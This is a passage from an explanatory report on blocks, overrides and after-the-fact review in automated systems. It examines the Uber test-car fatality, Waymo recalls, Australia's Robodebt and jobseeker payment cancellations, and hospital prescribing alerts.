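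FINRA recommends practices that would address several of the faults at Citigroup. It says firms should have a substitute ready when a piece of market data is missing, and should test whether their hard blocks trigger. Staff who release an order after a soft block should record their reasons, and a supervisor should separately review whether those reasons were good. This review turns a log of overrides into a detective control, provided the supervisor acts on the findings.

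In June 2026, the SEC proposed repealing a different rule, Rule 611, which generally prevents trades at prices worse than the best ones displayed on other exchanges. Morrison Foerster's *SEC proposes landmark rollback of core regulation* (2026) notes that the proposal includes conforming amendments to the Market Access Rule, which refers to Rule 611. These amendments appear to update cross-references and keep the duty to block orders before they are sent. The SEC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

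## Uber's fatal test-car crash in 2018

Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes to stop their faulty router, but a person overseeing a self-driving car may have only a few seconds. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. A camera inside the car recorded its operator, the only person who could still have stopped it, looking down toward her phone.

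The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal agency that investigates transport accidents but does not regulate. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added sensors, computers and its own driving system. An employee, called the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over if needed.

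| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The classification changes to "bicycle", still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | The classification returns to "other", now partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer around her |
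| 1.2 | The system classifies her as a bicycle directly in its path, recognises an emergency and withholds braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alarm and begins a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system took 4.4 seconds to get from detecting an object to recognising an emergency. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects. It treated every object in the "other" category as stationary. Uber had not programmed the system to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk, although its operators met such pedestrians often enough that their training covered them.

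### The braking that Uber switched off or held back

Volvo sells this model with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, a preventive control that can respond to pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the car's brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

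Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. The car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the result may be optimistic. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, re-enacted the crash on a closed course with a dummy and found that the standard car either avoided it or slowed down a lot.

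Uber also limited its own system's braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking, the system waited one second before acting, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but she got no alert that it had begun. The system then braked as hard as Uber allowed only if this would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, so it braked least in the most dangerous situations.

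The car's speed and braking rate allow a rough estimate of the effect of the one-second delay. The car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second when the system recognised the emergency, and police tests found that it could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road.

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 19.3² ÷ (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian at that moment. Full braking would have stopped it just short of her or, allowing for the time brakes take to build up force, slowed it to a low speed by the time it reached her. After the one-second wait, the car was less than 4 metres away from her.

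Uber added the wait because of false alarms. If a car brakes hard for a hazard that isn't there, which is a false block, the driver behind may run into it. The worry was reasonable, since 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode were rear-end collisions, though the NTSB does not say whether sudden braking caused any of them. Uber therefore relied on the operator to handle real emergencies.

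### One person left to notice

NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond. Drivers often react that quickly, but steering a car keeps their attention on the road in a way that watching a machine steer does not. NTSB cites research on "automation complacency", people's tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully when it rarely fails. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode.

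The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to the driver, because a new tablet made the notes easier to enter and the change let Uber run more cars. The second person could have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to look up. The driver also now had to look away from the road occasionally to take notes, with no one else watching it.

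### Video that managers rarely watched

The inward-facing camera helped investigators after the crash. The operator told them that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the impact, but the tablet's data showed that she had not. The video showed where she was looking, and the streaming records showed what was playing.

The recording could not have stopped this crash, because no person or program was watching it live. Even a supervisor watching live would have had only six seconds between the operator's last look down and the crash. The camera also did not deter the operator from looking down. Researchers have studied this kind of deterrence with police cameras.

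Uber's managers also had weeks or months to review videos of earlier trips, but they told the NTSB that they did so infrequently, usually after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, their checks caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. It kept records only of checks that found a violation, so nobody can calculate how common phone use was. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos.

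A review might have revealed the problem if the operator had behaved this way before, which the NTSB does not establish. If an operator looks down 34% of the time, a supervisor who checks ten random moments has about a 98% chance of seeing it at least once. One look down proves little, but several would justify watching the whole trip.

### Cause, recommendations and repairs

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited the pedestrian, who had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Putting the operator first is debatable, because the NTSB considers people very poor at monitoring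 automation and Uber had removed the other safeguards.

Most of the six recommendations called for checks before testing begins. The NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to require companies testing such cars to submit safety self-assessments, and to evaluate those assessments. It asked Arizona to require companies to submit an application that includes a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts review the application before granting a permit. It asked the association of state motor vehicle agencies to urge other states to do the same. It also asked Uber to finish building a formal safety management system.

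NHTSA preferred to act on evidence of defects. In a related dispute over driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's, NTSB had asked NHTSA to verify that manufacturers limited them to suitable roads. NHTSA replied that it did not plan to, but would use its powers if it identified a pattern of defects. NTSB's chairman called this "reactive, rather than proactive" position misguided in his Senate testimony, *Highly Automated Vehicles* (Sumwalt, 2019).

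Uber stopped testing the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put a second operator back in each car. It changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo to set which system's braking commands took priority, so Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also removed the one-second wait, allowed emergency braking even when it could only soften a collision, and made the software remember an object's earlier positions. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the wait, though only at the lower speed. Uber could evidently solve the technical problems that had justified removing these protections.

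Uber's new inward-facing camera system sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. If the test car in Tempe had had this system, the operator's 26.5-second look away would have set off an alert more than 20 minutes before the crash.

### What Waymo's recalls fixed, and how fast

Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Its records can help prevent later harm when the company or a regulator uses them to restrict the cars or change their software. When Waymo files a safety recall, the formal report of a defect and its remedy, the remedy is usually a software update, which can reach the whole fleet without a visit to a garage.

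Even so, the lesson from one car's mistake may come too late to help the next car. A Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backward at an angle, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Cuthbertson (2024) dates the crashes to 11 December 2023 in *Two driverless cars crash into the same truck, prompting first Waymo recall*. Waymo updated its fleet between late December and early January, according to CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024).

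Four later problems took longer to fix, or came back:

| Problem and first reported event | First limit on where cars drove | Software update | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a stopped school bus, 22 September 2025 | None reported | 5 November, after 44 days | More violations |
| Entering a flooded road, 20 April 2026 | Same day | Still in development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall | Cars entered flooded streets again in May |
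| Entering closed freeway lanes, 11 April 2026 | Phoenix first, then all freeways on 19 May, after 38 days | From 16 June, after 66 days | More incursions in the autumn |
| Losing sight of an officer directing traffic, 8 May 2026 | None reported | Mid-September to 6 November, up to 182 days | Not yet known |

Waymo's own monitoring found the September school-bus event, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). But BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district counted 19 violations, at least five of them after Waymo's reported fix. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had failed. A correction needs its own detective control to check whether it worked, and in this case the school district's count served as that control.

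Restricting Waymo's cars was quicker than repairing their software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car encountering a flooded road. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps across the fleet the same day, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement (2026). The limits were still too loose, however, and Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May.

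### California's freeway ban

In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo's safety committee started reviewing the events on 20 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo then restricted freeway driving only in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars drove into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo suspended all freeway driving the next day, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). Citigroup had made a similar mistake when it kept a basket limit in New York but had none in London.

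Waymo decided on 8 June to issue a recall and began updating 3,871 vehicles on 16 June, according to the recall data in *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Freeway rides resumed in July. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), citing a later filing, reports that cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

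California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* attributes the ban to three cars entering an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame and another trying to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

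Accounts differ on how quickly the DMV acted. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November and the other to the next day. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) places both in the week of the order. In either account, the DMV acted less than a week after these incidents but nearly six weeks after the first of the autumn series.

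The order bars one kind of driving until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work. Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in other states. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company filed two recalls on 19 November. One covered the cars' response to the officer's hand signals, which Waymo had already fixed after a collision. The other covered closed freeway lanes, a problem it was still working to fix. Waymo said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries.

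Waymo reports that its driverless cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human-driven vehicles. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling. If these figures hold on freeways, the ban could reduce safety somewhat by moving passengers into cars with human drivers. But the figures are averages over all of Waymo's driverless miles, and they can hide a rare failure that endangers road workers. The DMV still allows driverless cars on city streets, which limits the ban's effect. Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, the same kind of safeguard that Uber relied on in Tempe.

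## Automated welfare debts and payment cancellations in Australia

Robodebt was an automated Australian government program that used a faulty calculation to demand money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients. The government had more than four years to stop the program, compared with the few seconds the operator in Tempe had to prevent a death. Before the program began in 2015, a government lawyer had advised that the calculation was inconsistent with the law, but the government kept using it until November 2019.

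The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits and ran the debt program, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare law and policy. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), investigated both, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* condenses its findings. Amounts in this case are in Australian dollars.

### How averaging created debts

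Recipients told DHS what they earned each fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight fell as their earnings rose. The tax office held the yearly total that each employer reported. Robodebt compared the two records and, where they disagreed, often used income averaging, which spreads the yearly total evenly over 26 fortnights.

Suppose a person earns $26,000 in half a year of work and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no earnings while on benefits.

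| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings according to averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The person now appears to have hidden $13,000. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, a simplified version of the real rules, the false debt is

13 × 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $5,850

Averaging is reliable for people with steady earnings, but many welfare recipients work irregularly. In 2014, DHS compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed.

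Robodebt was meant as a detective control, since it looked for overpayments after DHS had made them. Some people really had been overpaid, because the reporting rules were complicated and people made mistakes. But the program treated a mismatch between two records as proof of a debt rather than as a reason to investigate further.

### The check that DHS removed

Before Robodebt, DHS staff reviewed these mismatches by hand. They seldom used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income had been regular. Robodebt dropped the manual review and sent people a letter asking them to confirm or correct their income. If they did neither, it could calculate a debt from the average.

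In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond, far more than DHS had assumed. A letter sent to an old address could lead to a debt. Those who did respond had to prove that they owed nothing, often with payslips and bank statements from years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that DHS had the power to demand these documents itself. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, DHS would not have raised a debt without evidence of earnings in the fortnight concerned.

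In early 2017, the minister for human services restored a manual step before the system calculated an averaged debt. The change did little good because staff still applied the same unlawful method.

The New Daily (2023) puts the number of victims at 433,000 and reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 of them. The government had expected the scheme to save $4.8 billion, but it saved about $406 million and cost $971 million to run and wind back, a net loss of $565 million. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after receiving debts. It linked a third death to one of the scheme's letters and was confident there had been others.

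### Ten warnings on record

| Date | Warning | Who received it | Could they stop the scheme? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | A DSS lawyer advised that averaged debts would be inconsistent with the law | DSS, which told DHS in January 2015 | DHS could drop the proposal, and DSS could object to ministers | DHS removed references to averaging from the proposal |
| Early 2016 and January 2017 | A compliance officer reported that staff lacked the information to calculate debts properly | DHS managers, then its secretary, the department's top official | The secretary could pause it | The secretary did not engage with the concerns |
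| From December 2016 | Recipients and welfare groups complained publicly | DHS and its minister | Yes, though the minister felt bound by Cabinet's decision | The minister changed the process but kept averaging |
| January to April 2017 | Complaints raised doubts about fairness and legality | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government | No, only recommend changes | Published a report that left legality open |
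| 8 March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging was not enough evidence for a debt | DHS | Yes | Did not appeal, and did not apply the ruling to other debts |
| 20 July 2017 | A senior barrister challenged the scheme's legality at a conference | DHS's chief lawyer and secretary | The secretary could pause it | Sought no outside legal advice |
| Early 2018 | Another tribunal decision criticised the scheme | DHS's new secretary | Yes | Asked whether DHS had made an error, and its chief lawyer said no |
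| 14 August 2018 | A law firm, Clayton Utz, sent draft advice on averaging | Officials at DSS | No, but they could tell those who could | Did not have it finalised or brief the minister |
| 27 March 2019 | Government solicitors advised that a recipient had a good chance of winning in court | DHS's secretary | Yes | DHS took five months to ask for a more senior opinion |
| 24 September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, gave an opinion against averaging | DHS's successor, Services Australia, then the minister on 29 October | Yes | The minister's diary records an order to stop on 8 November |

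Public servants had noticed the problem early and understood it well enough, so the records failed to lead to a remedy mainly because DHS did not decide to stop averaging. It could have paused the practice, as it did for some unfinished reviews between February and August 2017 before starting again.

### Why the warnings changed so little

Cabinet could have rejected the plan in March 2015, but the proposal it received said that DHS would not change how it assessed income. In February, the social services minister, Scott Morrison, had signed a briefing that said the plan needed new legislation. The Royal Commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the final proposal said otherwise.

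The tribunal's decisions were binding and could cancel a debt, but each concerned only one person. DHS went on using the same calculation for everyone else. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a paper published by the Federal Court of Australia, explains that decisions at the tribunal's first level were private and unpublished. By not appealing them, DHS avoided a public hearing at the next level.

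The Royal Commission concluded that the Ombudsman's investigation "did more harm than good", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT public*. The Commission found that DSS first withheld its 2014 legal advice, then handed it over with a false assurance that DHS had changed the plan in response. The acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, still had doubts. He later said he should have referred the department to the tribunal, according to InDaily South Australia's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). His office had drafted a passage on legality but left it out of the published report, which the government then cited in the scheme's defence.

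The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman and the other in connection with the 2015 Cabinet submission. It concluded that there was not enough admissible evidence to prove criminal offences.

Some officials also seem to have avoided learning anything they would have to act on. In January 2017, DHS's acting secretary asked for advice on whether averaging was lawful, which the department had never obtained. The Royal Commission found that the permanent secretary had staff stop work on the advice, out of concern that the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful. Later that year, the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers nearly finished a critical report, but DHS never took delivery of it. Clayton Utz's advice stayed in draft, although DSS paid for it. The Royal Commission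 later recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not.

A court ruling on income averaging would have been harder to ignore, and the Royal Commission found that DHS's strategy was to avoid one. A recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019, and DHS recalculated it five days later. DHS tried the same in a second case that June, but in October its own barrister advised that it had no arguable defence. On 19 November, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income.

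The government must have collected a large share of its $750 million after the tribunal ruled against DHS in March 2017. Collections were probably uneven, but if they were spread evenly from July 2015 to November 2019, the government took about $14 million a month, and about $460 million after the ruling.

### The government's reasons

Ministers wanted savings for the 2015 budget and said they were recovering taxpayers' money from people who were not entitled to it. DHS also argued that averaging was a long-standing practice, which was true but misleading, because staff had previously relied on other evidence too. It called averaging a last resort for people who had been given a chance to correct their income. The Royal Commission replied that this made no legal difference, because if the person did not answer, DHS still had no evidence of what they earned each fortnight.

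Critics also accused DHS of a 20% error rate, because about 20% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had not led to a debt. DHS denied that these letters were errors. Neither the 20% figure nor the 80% of letters that did lead to a debt measures accuracy, because DHS may have had good reason to send a letter that led to no debt, and the debts it did raise could be wrong.

### Repayments and settlements

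Recipients began a class action on the day of the November 2019 announcement. The government settled it in 2020 and reduced to zero all debts based even partly on averaging. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised that June, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* gives the terms as more than $720 million in repayments, $400 million in dropped demands and $112 million in compensation.

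The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence, and the claimants went back to court. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation. If the court approves the settlement, it would be the largest class action payout in Australian history. TRT World puts total repayment and compensation at $2.4 billion, which seems to include debts the government cancelled before anyone paid them.

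In September 2026, Parliament passed the Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill, according to *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on the legislation-tracking website OPAX. The bill exempts the new payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits, so that compensation for a false welfare debt does not reduce someone's welfare. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people stand to benefit.

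### A new law and the old software

Two months after the Royal Commission reported in July 2023, outside lawyers warned the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) that its software might be cancelling jobseekers' payments unlawfully. The payments came under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises people who miss compulsory tasks such as job applications and appointments. DEWR sets the framework's rules, and Services Australia decides on the penalties. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) examines what went wrong.

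Jobseekers who repeatedly miss tasks enter a "penalty zone", where a third failure can cost them four weeks of payments. Before April 2022, the law required Services Australia to cancel the payment if the person had persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" cancel to "may" cancel, so staff also had to decide whether cancellation was right in the person's circumstances. For example, someone who missed a morning appointment but came in that afternoon might have no reasonable excuse and still not deserve to lose four weeks of payments.

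Nobody changed the software, so it still cancelled a payment as soon as a staff member recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. Staff did not consider the new question either, so a staff member took part in each case but did not make the decision that the law required. According to the department's figures, 964 people lost payments this way.

DEWR's policy team had thought the change would only bring the law into line with existing practice, and assumed the legal team knew how the automation worked. The legal team assumed the policy team understood the new wording. In April 2021, before the bill reached Parliament, Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and called a discussion "critically important". DEWR replied that it intended no change in process, and Services Australia seems to have dropped the matter.

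Later checks missed the error because they relied on the agencies' own rules and understanding of the law. DEWR tested whether the program followed its business rules, and the Ombudsman could not establish that anyone had tested it against the law. Services Australia checked the quality of decisions, including whether they were lawful, but both agencies believed automatic cancellation was lawful. Knight Capital's staff had made a similar mistake when they assessed their trading controls.

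### Ten months from warning to pause

After the lawyers' warning in September 2023, DEWR took almost six weeks to formally seek advice. It received a draft of that advice in March 2024. DEWR's secretary paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the warning and more than two years after the law changed. Another 45 people then lost payments automatically under a related provision, and DEWR did not pause those cancellations until 24 September. It did not brief the Ombudsman until November.

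The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused cancellations as soon as it heard of the risk, but found that the March draft gave DEWR enough reason to act. Comparing the costs seems to strengthen the case for an immediate pause. Four weeks of payments came to roughly $1,400 to $1,700 per person at common 2025 rates, or about $1.5 million for all 964 people. The government would have lost little by waiting, even if all of them had deserved the penalty, while the jobseekers depended on payments that were already below the poverty line.

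In April 2020, DEWR's technicians found a software fault that kept jobseekers in the penalty zone too long, but the department did not release a fix until August 2023. That fault and a related one affected 1,165 jobseekers. The fixes then caused a third fault, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people.

The 2022 law also required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on matters such as fairness, privacy and freedom from bias. More than three years later, the secretary had not done so, and DEWR said it was waiting for a government-wide policy on automated decisions. The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have issued the rules and revised them later. In June 2025, the consultancy Deloitte concluded in a review that nobody could give assurance that the system's decisions were sound. DEWR accepted all the Ombudsman's recommendations, including one to keep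 cancellations paused until it had fixed the errors and could ensure that cancellations complied with the law.

### Reform is still mostly on paper

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with published business rules and a clear route to review. It also asked the government to consider a body to monitor and audit such systems. Such a body would improve detection, but the recommendation does not mention a power to suspend a system, a power the Ombudsman lacked. The EU's AI Act does include duties to suspend.

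Australia had no general law of this kind by early November 2026. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report, says the government was still preparing its framework almost two years after public consultation ended and had not said when a draft would appear.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require risk assessments and explanations, and would generally ban agencies from automating discretionary judgments. Such a ban would have covered the jobseeker cancellations after April 2022, but DEWR might still have broken it without noticing, because its teams did not realise that the new wording affected the software. The House of Representatives was still considering the bill in November.

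People also need to know that a computer was involved in a decision before they can challenge its role. In October 2025, Australia's information commissioner checked the websites of 23 agencies that the law allows to automate decisions. Only 17% disclosed on their official publication pages that they automated decisions, according to Mondaq's *Automated decision‑making and public reporting*.

Meanwhile, other agencies have been automating more. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes a tool that has set funding levels for aged care since November 2025. Human assessors enter the data but cannot override the result, even when they think it is wrong. Trading firms have good reason to stop staff from overriding a limit on erroneous orders, but here the same restriction stops staff from correcting the tool's errors. The Senate has passed a bill to restore the assessors'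 judgment, but the lower house had not passed it when iTnews reported on it in July 2026. A separate bill on disability insurance would let computers exercise discretion and make evaluative judgments, which Chaney's bill would generally reserve for people.

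## Hospital software that blocks an order or allows it and records it

Australia's aged-care assessors cannot override the tool that sets funding, even when they think it is wrong, but hospitals usually let staff override their software. The software warns a doctor about a risky prescription and then lets the doctor continue. In an emergency, it opens a restricted patient record to staff who ask for it and logs the access. Hospitals allow this because a false block can leave a sick person without treatment. In Philadelphia, researchers had to end a trial early because a block had kept four patients from getting treatment they needed.

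### A block on two drugs

The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, sold as Bactrim, slows the body's breakdown of warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Patients who take both are therefore much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, considered this one of the very few drug interactions that research had shown to matter, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system.

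Doctors tended to ignore ordinary warnings, so Strom and his colleagues tested a stronger one at two academic medical centres and published the results in the *Archives of Internal Medicine* in 2010. Between August 2006 and February 2007, they randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. When clinicians in the first group tried to order the two drugs together, the software rejected the order unless they certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. The researchers called this a "nearly hard stop", though strictly it was a soft block that took real effort to override. In the second group, a pharmacist called to raise the concern, as was usual practice.

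| | Nearly hard block | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Orders not repeated within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

If clinicians facing the block had dropped orders at the second group's rate, they would have dropped about 26, so the block stopped roughly 85 more orders than the pharmacists would have.

It also delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. A physician's blog post, *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams* (2010), describes the cases (CPOE is the software doctors use to order drugs). One patient received the antibiotic three days late, although the hospital's infectious-disease specialists had recommended it, and another never received it. One patient started warfarin a day late and another three days late. The university's review board, which oversees the ethics of research on people, stopped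 the trial after six months. The board had at first refused to approve the study because its members thought the block was so obviously better that it would be unethical to rely on the pharmacist's call alone for any patients.

Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, the trial is good evidence that a block changes what doctors order. It is much weaker evidence about whether patients were better off, because the researchers did not study patient outcomes. Nobody knows how many bleeds the block prevented. Four delays are too few to give a reliable rate. The researchers called the delays clinically important, though Penn Medicine reports that none of the four patients came to harm. The ten-minute measure also counts an order as dropped even if the doctor placed it again an hour later.

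Some of the blocked orders were probably right. Penn's hospitals kept giving both drugs to about 300 patients a year, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. According to the blog, doctors can prescribe the pair if they test the patient's clotting often, which is easy in a hospital. That test is a detective control, and it can work here because clotting usually changes over days, which leaves time to adjust the dose.

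Harmful delays like these seem uncommon, or at least researchers seldom report them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. It lists Strom's trial as an exception, along with a study in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten antibiotic courses. But a study that counts only changed prescriptions would miss such harm.

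### Warnings that doctors click through

Soft blocks rarely delay treatment for long, because clinicians override most of them. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, combined the available studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug interaction warnings. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

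An override may well be the right decision. The share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across hospitals. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, an evidence review for the US government, attributes much of the variation to the type of alert, so a high override rate doesn't establish that doctors are careless. There is also little evidence of what happens to the patients, since only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed looked at clinical outcomes.

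At a large hospital in Alabama, each drug allergy warning halts the order until the doctor accepts the warning or picks a reason to override it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports 101,492 of these warnings in 2023, about 11 for each patient who had any. Doctors overrode 98.9% of them.

Most of those overrides were probably sensible. Fewer than one warning in ten concerned the exact drug listed in the patient's allergy record, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the warning, and in 52% they had received it after staff recorded the allergy. But doctors also overrode 98.5% of the warnings where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. If they were weighing each warning, they should have overridden these much less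 often than the others. The rate looks more like the result of habit. Citigroup's trader may have had a similar habit with pop-up alerts, and people who approve an AI agent's actions one prompt at a time could easily develop one.

The recorded reasons are not much use to a later reviewer either. The most common, "Interaction noted, will take precautions", made up 42.8% of them. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers that they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option. Masud and colleagues think the hospital could perhaps safely drop 52% to 70% of the warnings, which would still leave at least 30,000 a year.

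A Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital used controls of three different strengths at the same time. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, analysed the 123,914 prescriptions that the hospital's software flagged in 2024.

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
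|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise, or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise | 3,427 | 96.9% |

Having to type a reason apparently made a great difference, but this was not an experiment, and the three levels probably covered different kinds of error. A single rule change also accounts for much of the total. In April 2024, pharmacists revised the dosage rules for a children's nasal spray, and flagged prescriptions for it rose from no more than four a month to 3,022 in May. The spray made up 15,113 of the 40,877 prescriptions that the system stopped that year. Those were caught errors if the new rule was right, but many were false blocks if it was too strict. Tang and colleagues did not measure delays or injuries, which might have helped show which was the case.

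The Shanghai system had a second check that let prescriptions through by default. When a doctor gave a reason and a pharmacist was online, the pharmacist had 30 seconds to object before the software issued the prescription. Pharmacists missed that deadline in 295 of 1,384 reviews. Doctors could reject objections, and they rejected 60 of the 220 that pharmacists made.

### Breaking the glass

Hospitals face a similar choice about who may read a patient's record. Many let staff "break the glass". *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes the usual arrangement, in which a clinician may override the normal access rules in a true emergency but must give a justification, and the software logs the access for later review.

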